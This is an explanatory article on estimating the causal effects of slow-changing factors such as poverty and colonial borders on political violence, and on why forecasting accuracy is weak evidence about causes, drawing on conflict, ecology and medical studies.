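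*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) starts from a causal diagram and fits a small, readable model for each variable using only its direct causes. To find out what would happen if poverty fell, for example, an analyst would first use the new poverty level to predict recent violence, then use that prediction to forecast future violence. Changing only poverty in an ordinary forecasting model would hold recent violence fixed and miss most of the effect.

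Zapata Gonzalez acknowledges that nobody can confirm in practice that a causal diagram is exactly right, but argues that drawing one at least makes the assumptions visible. Analysts can then repeat the calculation with a different plausible diagram. If the estimated effect of reducing poverty changes from large to zero, the estimate depends mainly on the diagram rather than the data.

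## How can the causal effect of a slow factor be estimated?

Machefer and colleagues could not estimate the effect of the national risk index on food crises because their fixed effects left almost no variation in the index to compare. The same problem arises with most slow factors. Several methods can avoid this problem, but they don't all estimate the same effect. A researcher therefore first has to decide which change in the factor to study, how long to allow for its effect to build up, and whether to include its effects through other variables.

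### Total and direct effects

In the worked example, next month's violence equals 0.9 times current violence plus 0.1 times poverty *s*, plus noise. A researcher with data on many such countries could regress next month's violence on poverty in three ways.

| Also in the regression | Coefficient on poverty | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | The difference in violence between countries whose poverty has always differed by one unit |
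| Current violence | 0.1 | The effect of one more unit of poverty after one month |
| A constant for each country | None | The effect of changes in poverty within a country, of which there are none |

All three results are correct. The 1 is the total effect, which includes everything that poverty has done through earlier violence. The 0.1 is a direct effect, the part that remains when current violence stays fixed:

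$$E[Y_{t+1} \mid do(s+1),\, do(y_t)] - E[Y_{t+1} \mid do(s),\, do(y_t)]$$

A government that wants to know what reducing poverty would achieve over ten years needs the total effect. The regression that includes current violence would underestimate the benefit by a factor of ten, because current violence is a mediator and most of the effect passes through it. For a one-year plan, the government needs the effect after a year, which differs from both of these numbers. It is 0.72, the coefficient on poverty in a regression of violence twelve months ahead on current violence and poverty.

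Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, warn against the "Table 2 fallacy" of reading every coefficient in one regression as a total effect. In the worked system's regression with both covariates, the coefficient of 0.9 on current violence is its total effect on next month's violence, but the coefficient of 0.1 on poverty is only its direct effect. In general, each factor needs its own regression to estimate its total effect.

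### Comparing countries, or one country over time

The regression on poverty alone gives the right answer only because nothing else in the worked system differs between countries. Suppose that each unit of institutional weakness also adds 0.1 to violence each month, and that institutional weakness has the same variance as poverty and a correlation of 0.6 with it. The coefficient on poverty is then 1.6, because poorer countries also tend to have weaker institutions. Adding an accurate measure of institutions to the regression would bring the coefficient back to 1, but no dataset measures everything that differs between countries such as Haiti and Senegal.

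Country fixed effects remove institutions and every other lasting difference between countries, measured or not, but they also remove the lasting differences in poverty. If poverty drifts within each country with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of its standard deviation between countries, the researcher can still estimate an effect, but needs about a hundred times as many observations to match the precision of a comparison between countries. Measurement error also biases the estimate more. Random errors with a variance of 0.01 would shrink the estimate by 1% in a comparison between countries, but by half within countries, where the true variance of poverty is also 0.01.

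Comparisons between countries can also look more precise than they are. A country's mountains are the same every year, so 35 years of data on them contain little more information than one year. Van der Maat (2018), in *Simplified complexity*, studied the onset of civil conflict in 175 countries from 1970 to 2004, using 4,765 country-years. In the usual yearly regression, mountainous terrain and social divisions both had statistically significant associations with conflict. Van der Maat then drew repeated samples of 175 country-years and recorded whether each country had a conflict at any time in the period. The standard errors for both factors became four times larger, and neither association remained significant. Low income, a large population and economic inequality still predicted conflict.

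### Long differences, matching and instruments

A long difference compares the change in a factor over many years with the change in the outcome. Like fixed effects, it removes lasting differences between countries, but it allows more time for the factor to change and for the effect to build up. Suppose poverty in the worked system shifts once, by a different amount in each country. Violence changes by 0.1 per unit of poverty after one month and by almost 1 after five years. The variance of the noise also grows, from 0.2 to about 2, but each country still provides about ten times as much information about the effect over five years as over one month.

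The drawback is that each country contributes only one observation, and much else can change in five years. War also makes countries poorer, so a researcher has to establish which change came first. *Redemption through Rebellion* (2019) studies the division of an ethnic group's territory by state borders, which usually stays fixed but sometimes changes abruptly. Past increases in division raised the risk of political violence, largely through demands to reunite the territory. However, the wars that moved the borders may have left grievances of their own, which could also explain the higher risk.

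Matching compares units that have similar measured attributes but differ in the factor of interest. To study the effect of poverty, a researcher could compare poorer and richer countries with similar terrain, population and colonial history. Matching cannot balance unmeasured attributes, and some countries have no good match.

Van der Maat used matching to hold the slow factors constant and look for a trigger. He estimated each country's risk of conflict from its slow attributes, then compared years after an economic crisis (a fall in GDP of at least 10%) with other years at nearly the same risk. The ordinary yearly regression had found no clear effect of crises. After matching, a crisis raised the probability of a conflict starting within two years from 9% to 15%, and in the half of the sample at greatest risk from 17% to 32%. Slow factors seem to determine how much a crisis raises the risk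 of conflict. However, the political troubles that precede a war could also cause the crisis.

An instrument is a variable that changes the factor but is unrelated to the confounders and affects the outcome only through the factor. Researchers have used rainfall as an instrument for income in farming economies. In an invented example, drought lowers income by 5% and raises the probability of conflict by 2 percentage points. Dividing 2 by 5 gives an effect of 0.4 percentage points for each 1% of income lost.

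If drought also makes roads easier for armed groups to use, and this accounts for 0.5 of the 2 points, the true effect is 0.3. The error is larger if the instrument is weak. If the drought lowered income by only 1%, the same half point would add 0.5 to the estimate instead of 0.1. Even a perfect rainfall instrument would give only the effect of a bad year, which may differ a lot from the effect of being a poor country for decades.

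### Double selection

Most of these methods still require the researcher to adjust for some measured confounders, and there may be hundreds of candidates. It is tempting to let a lasso choose the ones that help to predict the outcome. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, showed that this can badly bias the estimated effect. In a supplementary appendix, they explain the problem with a single control *x*:

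$$y = \alpha d + \beta x + \zeta, \qquad d = \gamma x + v$$

Here *d* is the factor of interest, which they call the treatment, α is its effect, and ζ and *v* are noise. If *x* has variance 1 and the lasso drops it, the regression of *y* on *d* alone gives on average

$$\alpha + \frac{\beta\gamma}{\text{Var}(d)}$$

The lasso drops the control *x* when β is small relative to its standard error. But the bias from dropping *x* also depends on γ, the relationship between *x* and the treatment *d*, which a model of the outcome doesn't account for. A strong relationship makes the lasso more likely to drop *x*, because *x* adds little to the forecast once the model includes *d*.

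Suppose that poverty raises violence by 0.5 per unit and weak institutions raise it by 0.3, that both have variance 1, and that institutions account for 80% of the variance in poverty. With 100 countries and noise of variance 1, the coefficient on institutions has a standard error of 0.22. It usually fails a significance test, so the researcher drops institutions from the regression. The estimated effect of poverty is then about 0.77 instead of 0.5, with a standard error of only 0.10. The 95% confidence interval misses the true effect about three times in four.

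Double selection adds a step that predicts the treatment:

1. Use a lasso to select the controls that predict the treatment.
2. Use another lasso to select the controls that predict the outcome.
3. Run an ordinary regression of the outcome on the treatment and every control selected in either step.

In the example, institutions predict poverty so well (with a *t*-statistic of about 20) that step 1 always keeps them. The estimate is then correct on average, but its standard error rises to 0.22 because the two factors are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. More generally, the method drops a control only if β and γ are both at most around $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The bias depends on their product, which is around $1/n$ and so negligible next to a standard error of around $1/\sqrt{n}$.

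Belloni and colleagues tested this in simulations with 100 observations, 200 candidate controls and a true effect of 0.5. In one design, the controls explained 80% of the variance in the treatment but none of the variance in the outcome, because their direct effect on the outcome exactly offset their effect through the treatment. A test that should reject the true effect 5% of the time rejected it 98.7% of the time when the lasso selected controls for the outcome only, and 7.4% of the time with double selection.

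Belloni and colleagues also re-examined Donohue and Levitt's study, which concluded that legal abortion reduced crime in the United States. The data cover 48 states over 12 years, and they assembled 251 possible controls. For murder, the lasso selected eight controls that predicted the abortion rate and none that predicted murder, so a researcher who had chosen controls only for predicting murder would have included none from the list. The estimated effect on murder went from −0.204 (standard error 0.068) with the original controls to 0.006 (0.280) with double selection. The selected controls included each state's initial abortion rate, and Belloni and colleagues concluded that they could not separate the effect of abortion from that of some persistent difference between states with these data. The estimate for property crime hardly changed, though it became less precise.

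Double selection can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator. If the candidate controls in the worked system include current violence, the method will select it, since it is strongly related to both poverty and future violence, and the estimated effect of poverty will fall from 1 to 0.1. Researchers therefore have to use subject knowledge to remove mediators from the candidates first. The method also assumes that a fairly small number of controls captures most of the confounding, which may not hold for data like those in which Giannone and colleagues found an illusion of sparsity. And it can only select confounders that are in the dataset.

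### Ethnic groups split by colonial borders

In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control assign the factor independently of other causes of the outcome, so unmeasured confounders matter much less. In *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2016) used the borders that European powers drew across Africa in the late nineteenth century. The Europeans knew little about the places they were dividing. Most of the borders survived independence, leaving many ethnic groups split between countries.

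To measure the effect, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou laid modern borders over a map of 825 ethnic homelands from around the time of colonisation. They counted a homeland as split if at least 10% of its area fell outside its main country, as 229 (28%) did. They then compared political violence from 1997 to 2013 in 1,212 areas, each the part of one homeland that lies in one country.

If the borders were arbitrary, split and unsplit homelands should have been similar beforehand. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou found that split homelands were larger and somewhat more likely to contain a lake, but they found no significant differences in farmland quality, elevation, malaria, distance from the coast, oil, diamonds, precolonial wars or exposure to the slave trade.

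Their regressions include these geographical traits and a constant for each country. The constants remove everything that a country's homelands share, such as its national government and colonial history, but they don't remove the factor, because most countries contain both split and unsplit homelands. A constant for each homeland would have removed the factor completely.

| Outcome | All areas | Areas near a border |
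|---|---|---|
| Number of violent events | 57% higher | about 80% higher |
| Probability of any violent event | 7 to 8 points higher | 8 to 9 points higher |
| Number of deadly events | 40% higher | about 60% higher |

The second column covers areas whose centre is within about 61 kilometres of a border, so split homelands are unlikely to be more violent only because they are near a border. Violence was also higher in areas whose neighbours were split. Ignoring this spillover would tend to understate the effect of splitting, because the borders also increased violence in some unsplit homelands.

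Armies from neighbouring countries intervened more often in split homelands, and governments and rebels fought more there. Riots, protests and fighting between non-state groups were no more common. This pattern fits the explanation that split groups receive help from relatives across the border, or that neighbouring governments use them against the government of the country they live in.

This is a total effect that has built up over more than a century. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou also found that split groups face discrimination more often. The total effect includes the effect of that discrimination, so controlling for discrimination or for earlier violence would have left out part of it. The estimate measures the effect of drawing a border through a homeland. Moving the border now would be a different intervention and could itself start a war.

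A forecaster could ignore the borders, like other fixed factors, and lose little accuracy. In a later analysis, *Why does ethnic partition foster violence?*, Ito (2021) studied 239 African groups that their governments had excluded from power, 89 of them split by borders. According to the online appendix, being split raised the probability that a group would enter an armed conflict with the government by 0.82 percentage points a year (standard error 0.28). This is a large effect, since the average probability was less than 2% a year. But if split groups make up about 37% of the observations, as they do of the groups, knowing which groups are split would reduce the squared error of a yearly forecast by less than 0.1%.

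Ito found the borders somewhat less arbitrary than Michalopoulos and Papaioannou had. In some models, groups in higher or more heavily farmed areas were more likely to be split. But this hardly changed the estimated effect, which averaged 0.83 points across all 1,024 possible combinations of ten control variables.

Restricting the sample to excluded groups is a more serious concern. If being split makes a group more likely to be excluded, exclusion is a mediator, and selecting on it could distort the estimated effect. Ito found no significant relationship between being split and exclusion, but the estimate was 4.5 points with a standard error of 3, which doesn't rule out an increase as large as the 7 points that Michalopoulos and Papaioannou reported for discrimination.

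Ito also estimated the direct effects of being split by a border, using sequential g-estimation instead of simply adding the mediator, discrimination, to the regression. Group size may affect both discrimination and conflict, and a border can change it by cutting a group in two. A regression that included discrimination but not group size would therefore be confounded, and one that included both would also remove the effect that runs through group size. Sequential g-estimation first estimates the effect of discrimination with group size in the model, then subtracts that effect from the outcome, and finally regresses what remains on whether the group is split, using only controls that predate the borders. Ito concluded that being split raises the risk of conflict most for large groups.

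### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

No test can show that a natural experiment is free of hidden confounders, but a sensitivity analysis can show how strong they would have to be to change the conclusion. When Michalopoulos and Papaioannou added country constants and geographical traits as controls, the share of variation their model explained rose from 37% to 65%, but the estimated effect of being split hardly changed. They argued that any hidden confounder would need to be far more influential than these controls to explain the effect.

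This is reassuring only if the hidden confounder resembles the controls. As double selection shows, the bias from an omitted variable depends on its relationship with both the treatment and the outcome. Adding controls that predict violence well but have little to do with where the borders run would leave the estimate unchanged, even if a hidden variable closely related to the borders was biasing it.

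Ito calculated an E-value, the measure of hidden confounding that Machefer and colleagues used for food crises. For a risk ratio *RR* above 1, the formula is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

Being split multiplied the odds of conflict by 1.42. For rare events the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so the E-value is 2.19, higher than nearly all those in the food-crisis study. Ito concludes that only comparatively strong confounding could explain the whole effect, but adding the ten controls had already lowered the odds ratio from 1.83 to 1.42. On the model's logarithmic scale, that removed about 40% of the estimate, from 0.61 to 0.35. Hidden confounders with about 1.4 times the combined influence of those controls would remove the rest. Ito mentions one candidate, the ethnic groups' precolonial political institutions, which may have affected both where the Europeans drew the borders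 and how often the groups later rebelled.

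## When is forecasting performance evidence about causes?

Natural experiments such as the African borders are rare, so most claims about the causes of war depend on regressions with confounders that nobody can measure completely. Some political scientists have proposed forecasting as another check. They argue that if a theory's proposed causes of war are real, a model built on the theory should forecast wars that were not in the data used to fit it.

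### Significant variables that forecast poorly

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, compared the statistical significance of the variables in two influential models of civil war with their predictive power. They concluded that focusing on significance can distort our view of what matters most to the onset of conflict. This is partly because, in a regression with *n* observations, a covariate with a *t*-statistic of 2 accounts for only about 4/*n* of the variance that the other covariates leave unexplained. With 6,000 country-years that is 0.07%, so the covariate is significant but almost useless for forecasting.

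One of the two models comes from a 2003 article by James Fearon and David Laitin, among the most cited works on civil war. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, tested it on the decade after its data ended. They took each country's estimated risk for 1999 and calculated how the probability of at least one onset would build up from 2000 to 2009. With a warning threshold of 0.5, the model caught two of 40 onsets and raised no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.1, it caught 15 and raised 245 false alarms. Its AUC was 0.65. (In a draft from December 2012, Ward and colleagues had reported two of 33, based on a somewhat different list of onsets.)

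A threshold of 0.5 is a harsh test for events this rare. Both onsets the model caught were in Nigeria, where the estimated risk was about 15% a year and passed 0.5 only when accumulated over five years. Suppose half of all countries have a 1% risk of civil war each year, and poverty raises the risk to 5% in the other half. The average is 3%, the same as 40 onsets in 1,310 country-years. A forecaster who knew every country's exact risk would catch no onsets at a threshold of 0.5 and have an AUC of 0.67, even though poverty makes war five times as likely.

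The model predicts too few onsets. Its yearly risks add up to 1.86 onsets in 2000, or about 19 in ten years, against 40 observed. Ward and colleagues report that it vastly overpredicts, with about 81 onsets expected, but they reached 81 by adding up the cumulative probabilities, which counts the same risk many times.

Fearon and Laitin's model ranks countries by risk better than it classifies them with a probability threshold. *Prediction and cross validation* (Kindel, 2016) reports cross-validated AUCs of 0.74 for this model and 0.81 for Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler's. But cross-validation is an easier test than forecasting a new decade, because the training data include other years from the same countries.

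Ward and colleagues write that the poor forecasts are "not an indictment" of Fearon and Laitin's work. They argue for forecasting mainly because it makes researchers commit to one model beforehand, which prevents them from choosing an explanation after the event. For example, many commentators attributed the Arab Spring to social media, although unemployment, ageing dictators and religious divisions were also present and had long been used to explain uprisings.

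This is a good reason to test theories on new data, but a high score can also mislead. Ward and colleagues' newer model, which uses news reports of protests and clashes, had an AUC of 0.98 on held-out months, though nearly all the conflicts in those months were already under way. For the four conflicts that began during the test, the model gave probabilities of 0.26 for Senegal, 0.11 for Nigeria, and less than 0.0005 each for Libya and Syria.

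### Can a theory beat the outcome's own past?

Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, object that researchers usually test theories against a null hypothesis of no relationship, which is rarely true in politics and therefore easy to reject. They propose that a theory should have to beat a benchmark that uses only the outcome's own past, on data not used to fit either model.

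They tried this by forecasting which states would start conflicts with which others in each year from 1979 to 2001. The benchmark used statistics on the network of conflicts over the previous one, five or ten years, such as how many enemies two states had in common. A second group of models used eight standard covariates, including distance, trade, alliances and joint democracy (whether both states are democracies). A third group used both.

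Cranmer and Desmarais measured accuracy mainly by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that do fight, and recall is the share of fighting pairs that the model flags. The area is roughly the average precision as the forecaster lowers the threshold to catch more conflicts. The best model, an elastic net with only the network statistics from the previous five years, had an area slightly over 0.07, compared with less than 0.01 for a random ranking. Adding the covariates usually lowered the area. Cranmer and Desmarais interpret the 0.07 as predicting about 7% of conflicts, but the area averages precision and does not measure the share of conflicts caught.

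The ranking of the models depended on the accuracy measure. By the ordinary AUC, the models with only covariates consistently beat those with only network statistics. Distance and shared borders probably explain this, since they rule out the many pairs of far-apart states that are very unlikely to fight. The precision-recall curve, by contrast, mostly reflects how well a model ranks the few likely combatants. In most years, the models with and without covariates were about equally accurate. The safer conclusion is therefore that the covariates added little, not that they made the forecasts worse.

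Cranmer and Desmarais also argue, mistakenly, that if theory can improve a forecast only marginally, it can add only marginally to our understanding of the problem. Poverty in the worked system is a counterexample. They warn in a footnote against controlling for anything determined after the causal variable, and for a lasting trait such as democracy, the past five years of conflict are such a control.

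### The dispute in ecology

Ecologists have argued about the same issue, mostly over Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which they often use to choose between regression models. It estimates how well a model would predict new data:

$$AIC = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The analyst picks the model with the lowest value. Arif and MacNeil (2022), in *Predictive models aren't for causal inference*, argue that this method can bias causal estimates and recommend choosing covariates from a causal diagram instead. Addicott, Fenichel and colleagues (2022), in *Toward an improved understanding of causation in the ecological sciences*, similarly object that such criteria select models for how well they reproduce outcomes, not for how accurately they represent causal effects.

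Suppose fishing removes the fish that graze on seaweed, and the seaweed then smothers coral. Each unit of fishing raises seaweed by 0.8 units, and each unit of seaweed lowers coral by 0.5 units, so each unit of fishing lowers coral by 0.4 units. Once the model includes seaweed, fishing adds nothing to the forecast. AIC keeps a covariate that adds nothing only if chance raises 2 ln *L* by more than 2, which happens in about 16% of large samples. In the other 84%, the selected model leaves out fishing, and a manager who used it to identify causes would see no reason to limit the catch.

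The 16% is also a problem. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* notes that criteria designed for prediction tend to include spurious covariates, and that predicting the result of a manipulation, such as a larger harvest, depends on getting the mechanisms right. A stricter criterion would not help. The Bayesian information criterion replaces the penalty 2*k* with *k* ln *n*, so with 1,000 observations it would leave out fishing more than 99% of the time.

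Covariates can predict well without any plausible connection to the outcome. *A modern method of multiple working hypotheses to improve inference in ecology* describes an experiment in which researchers projected 20 paintings onto a map of Europe and its surroundings and used them to predict where species live. For one land snail, the paintings scored better than 20 real measures of climate and terrain. The researchers had split the snail's recorded locations at random for training and testing, so many test sites probably lay close to training sites, where the colours were similar. The paintings would have predicted much less accurately in a region absent from the training data.

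Nichols and Cooch (2025), in *Predictive models are indeed useful for causal inference*, agree that searching many covariates for the best predictors of an outcome, without a causal hypothesis, is useful mainly for generating hypotheses. But they defend a different use of prediction, in which researchers start from specific causal hypotheses, derive what each one predicts, and compare the predictions with observations. They prefer hypotheses about the rates of processes behind a population's size, such as survival, recruitment and local extinction.

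Suppose that hunters shoot 20% of a duck population each year and 48% of the ducks survive the year. If hunting deaths come on top of natural ones, halving the hunt should raise survival to 48% × 0.9/0.8 = 54%. If the ducks that hunters spare would die of hunger or disease anyway, survival should stay at 48%. Managers then halve the hunt, and a survey with a standard error of 3 points finds that 54% survive. This result is about seven times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. A mild winter could also have raised survival, so the test would be more convincing if the managers varied the hunt over several years.

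A forecast tests a causal hypothesis only if rival hypotheses lead to different forecasts. Here the forecasts differ because the managers changed the supposed cause. By contrast, infant mortality would forecast political instability about equally well whether it caused the instability or was a proxy for weak government, so a successful forecast favours neither explanation.

Forecast error is also a poor guide for choosing a model to estimate an effect. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (Doutreligne and Varoquaux, 2025) compared several selection measures on simulated data and three health datasets, and mean squared error performed worst. Suppose a treatment given to a random half of patients adds one month of life, while survival otherwise varies with a standard deviation of ten months. A model that ignores the treatment has a squared error only 0.25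 higher than one with the correct effect, out of about 100. A model that misses the effect but accounts slightly better for the patients' illnesses would therefore have the lower error and be selected.

### Removing one relation at a time

Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *Beyond Coefficients*, propose a test for single relations inside a forecasting model. They call a relation "forecast-necessary" if removing it makes the forecasts significantly worse. They present this as an extension of Granger causality to nonlinear models and do not claim that it identifies structural causes. The test has four steps:

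1. Train a neural network that forecasts each variable as a sum of separate functions, one for each past value of each variable.
2. Set the functions that link variable *j* to the outcome to zero, without retraining the rest.
3. For each held-out period, calculate the loss differential $d_t = L_t^{(-j)} - L_t$, the squared error without the relation minus the squared error with it.
4. Divide the average of $d_t$ by its standard error, allowing for correlation over time.

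The last step is the Diebold-Mariano test, which economists use to compare two forecasts. A statistic above about 1.64 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

Kuskova and colleagues applied the method to 16 indicators of democracy in 139 countries, training on data from 1990 to 2019 and testing on data from 2020 to 2024. The table shows their results for two possible influences on suffrage. The score in the first row measures how much each one makes the forecast vary.

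| | Equal protection | Equal access |
|---|---|---|
| Size of contribution (score) | 0.0056 | 0.0065 |
| Diebold-Mariano statistic | 5.54 | 1.02 |
| Rise in squared error when removed | 0.003% | 0.0005% |
| Forecast-necessary? | Yes | No |

Equal access has the higher score, but the model forecasts almost as well without it. The method can therefore keep a researcher from reading a high score as proof that the forecast depends on a variable.

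The test is much weaker evidence about variables that pass it. Removing equal protection raised the error by only 0.003%, but the *p*-value was about 0.00000001, because small, consistent differences become significant across 695 country-years. *The perils of policy by p-value* objected to ranking variables by significance, and the label "forecast-necessary" has the same problem. With 16 variables there are 240 possible relations, so about 12 would pass by chance if none mattered. Kuskova and colleagues therefore recommend correcting for multiple tests.

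Kuskova and colleagues did not retrain the model after removing equal protection, so they could not establish their claim that its contribution "cannot be recovered once removed". They acknowledge elsewhere that the other components might adapt. The result also depends on the quality of the model, because a relation that helps a poor model may be unnecessary in a good one. This model's squared error was 0.58, apparently on data standardised to a variance of 1, which is large for indicators that usually change little from year to year. Repeating last year's value might well have forecast better.

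Even with retraining and an excellent model, a proxy could pass the test and a cause could fail it, for the same reasons as in a Granger test.

### A causal model can lose after a sudden change

Economists have long known that models with causal information often fail to beat simple extrapolation, as *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* notes. Michael Clements and David Hendry explained why in *On winning forecasting competitions in economics* (1999). If the economy shifts suddenly to a new level, a causal model need not forecast best, and models without causal variables will do better at short horizons when the test period includes the time after the shift.

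The worked system illustrates this. Suppose weapons start flowing into a region and add 0.3 to violence every month, and the forecaster has no data on weapons. The causal model, which predicts next month's violence as 0.9 times current violence plus 0.1 times poverty, still has the correct coefficients. The competing model predicts that violence will stay at its current level. The table shows both models' squared errors one month ahead.

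| | Causal model | Same as last month |
|---|---|---|
| Before the weapons arrive | 0.190 | 0.200 |
| Once violence has settled at its new level | 0.280 | 0.200 |

The causal model now forecasts 0.3 too low every month, while last month's violence already includes the effect of the weapons. A forecaster who saw only the second row might discard poverty as a cause, although its effect has not changed. Adding the average of the causal model's last twelve errors to its forecast, a simple version of what economists call an intercept correction, would lower the model's error to 0.206.

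*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) concludes that a wrongly specified model rarely causes forecast failure by itself, while sudden shifts do. A run of bad forecasts is therefore better evidence of a sudden shift than of wrong causes in the model.

Hendry and Mizon (2001), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts*, point out that a model without causal content may forecast best and still have no policy implications. If the government reduced poverty, for example, a forecaster who extrapolated past violence would need a causal model to know how far to lower the forecast.

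### When does a null result count against a cause?

Suppose that adding a factor to a model does not improve its forecasts. This is evidence against the factor as a cause only if a real effect would probably have improved them, which requires five conditions:

- **The factor varied** in the data, among the cases that the model compares. A model of one country can't test the effect of terrain.
- **The horizon was long enough** for the effect to build up.
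- **The model contained no mediator or proxy** that already carried the factor's information.
- **Nothing offset the effect**, such as a policy that responds to the factor or a confounder that works in the opposite direction.
- **The test had power**, meaning a good chance of detecting an effect of the claimed size.

Chadefaux and Schincariol's finding that structural covariates add nothing to forecasts based on past violence, for example, does not meet the condition on mediators, because past conflict is a mediator for causes such as drought or bad government. A model that leaves out past conflict is more informative about the total effects of these causes, provided that it includes the confounders. Mittermaier and Gottwick regard models without past conflict as artificially limited and doubt what researchers can learn from them, but this criticism is right about forecasting, not about estimating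 total effects.

Power can be calculated in advance. Let *r* be the proportional reduction in squared error that the factor would bring if the causal claim were true. For a one-sided Diebold-Mariano test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of independent forecasts must be roughly

$$n \approx \frac{25}{r}$$

This assumes that the forecaster knows the best weights, so in practice the test needs more forecasts. In the worked system, with only current violence in the model, *r* is 2.6% at one month and the test needs about 950 forecasts. With ten years of monthly data, *r* falls to 0.6% and the test needs about 4,000. In the invented world where poverty makes civil war five times as likely, *r* is 1.4% and the test needs about 1,800 country-years. With the 1,310 country-years that Ward and colleagues had, the test would miss this very large effect about three times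 in ten.

### Applying the conditions to joint democracy

Cranmer and Desmarais's elastic nets regularly dropped joint democracy. This seems to count against the democratic peace, the claim that democracies rarely fight each other because they are democracies.

Joint democracy varied enough, since the data include many pairs of democracies and many other pairs, and a number of countries changed regime in this period. The one-year horizon is harder to judge. It is long enough to show the effect if voters restrain their leaders during a crisis, but far too short if the effect comes from democracies gradually building trust and shared institutions.

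The condition on mediators is not met. The models that dropped joint democracy included several years of past conflicts, which already reflect any effect of democracy on peace. They also included shared membership in international organisations, which the elastic net usually kept. If democracies join more organisations together because they are democracies, shared membership also reflects part of that effect.

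Diplomats and peacekeepers concentrate on the pairs of states most likely to fight, which would narrow the gap in war rates between pairs of democracies and other pairs. Any offsetting is probably incomplete, because wars between other pairs still happen.

The accuracy measure is a bigger concern for power than the number of cases. There are more than 20,000 ordered pairs of states each year, although conflicts in the same year are often connected. Norway and Portugal were already very unlikely to fight for many reasons, so knowing that both are democracies only moves them further down near the bottom of a ranking of pairs by predicted risk. The precision-recall curve depends mostly on the top of that ranking, so it would hardly change.

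The null result is therefore weak evidence against the democratic peace. A better test would forecast conflicts over a decade from the regimes at its start, along with distance, borders and military power measured before then, and would not use any later conflicts as predictors. If joint democracy did not improve such a forecast, a large effect would be doubtful. If it did, the Cold War would remain a rival explanation, since many democracies were on the same side against the Soviet Union.

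## How should a forecasting model's selected covariates be reported?

Most readers of a forecasting study cannot run tests like these, so they rely on what the researchers write about the covariates. Reviews of medical research show that researchers often describe predictors as if they were causes.

### How common is the confusion?

Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*, reviewed 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields and found that 46 (26%) mixed up prediction and causation in their methods or conclusions. The rate was 22% among the 127 studies with a causal aim and 38% among the 47 prediction studies.

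In the causal studies, the most common mistake was choosing control variables by how well they predicted the outcome. Belloni and colleagues showed that this can badly bias an estimated effect. In 14 of the 47 prediction studies, the researchers interpreted predictors as causes, often suggesting that changing them would improve patients' prospects. One study that developed a dementia risk score reported that a higher body mass index had protective effects. But dementia can cause weight loss years before diagnosis, so low weight may predict it without causing it. Similarly, Ramspek and colleagues note that people who take medication are more likely to die than people who don't, but that this is no reason to stop taking it.

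One researcher classified most of the studies alone, so the 26% depends partly on that researcher's judgement. Ramspek and colleagues think the rate is probably higher in less prestigious journals.

A newer review, *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and colleagues, 2025), found that 32 of 40 studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis (80%) confused prediction with causation, a much higher rate. Of the 30 studies with a predictive question or method, 15 interpreted predictors as causes and 19 recommended interventions to change them. The two reviews' rates aren't directly comparable, because the newer review covered one narrow topic and adapted the criteria. But both found that prediction studies often end with causal advice.

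Causal wording is not a mistake in itself. According to *What question are we trying to answer?*, 86% of 200 veterinary studies used it, but most of those examined more closely seemed to have a causal aim. All these counts come from health research, so they don't establish the rate among conflict forecasters.

### What the reporting guidelines cover

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main guideline for reporting medical prediction models, whether they use ordinary regression or machine learning. Several of its 27 checklist items are relevant to interpreting a covariate's weight. Under these items, researchers should report the forecast horizon, how they chose the initial predictors, whether they removed any before fitting, and how they rescaled them. They should also report whether and how they examined differences between hospitals or countries.

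No item in the TRIPOD+AI checklist requires researchers to state whether the predictors are causes. Under the interpretation item, they should interpret the results overall in light of the study's objectives, fairness and earlier research. The longer version, *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), adds that the interpretation should not go beyond the findings, to prevent "spin". That would rule out most causal advice, but a researcher who already thinks of a high SHAP value as an effect might not notice that such advice goes beyond the findings. The separate checklist for abstracts includes a summary of the predictors in the final model, with no warning about how to interpret them.

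TRIPOD+AI is a minimum standard, so researchers can add such a warning themselves. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP value for embryo quality or the woman's age is not evidence that changing that variable would change the chance of a birth. By contrast, *Machine learning for prediction of Helicobacter pylori infection* presents SHAP as a way to determine whether a feature is a protective or risk factor.

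### Keeping prediction and causation apart

A ranking of covariates should appear with the outcome, the forecast horizon and the other information the model used, since the ranking depends on all three. A caption might read, "Weights for forecasting next month's deaths, from a separate model for each country that includes the past year's deaths." A reader could then see that terrain could not receive a weight, because it doesn't change from month to month within a country.

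Researchers should also list the covariates they removed before fitting. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) recommends dropping predictors that hardly vary, such as age in a dataset where everyone is between 25 and 45. This is good advice for forecasting, but a reader who sees only the final list might conclude that the researchers had tested age and found it useless.

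"Predictor" is a better word than "driver" for a covariate in a forecasting model. Ramspek and colleagues suggest keeping "risk factor" and "causal factor" for causal research, and "predictor" and "prognostic factor" for prediction. Schooling and Jones would drop "risk factor" because people use it in both senses. The psychologist Del Giudice calls the mistake of using models built for prediction as explanations the "Prediction-Explanation Fallacy".

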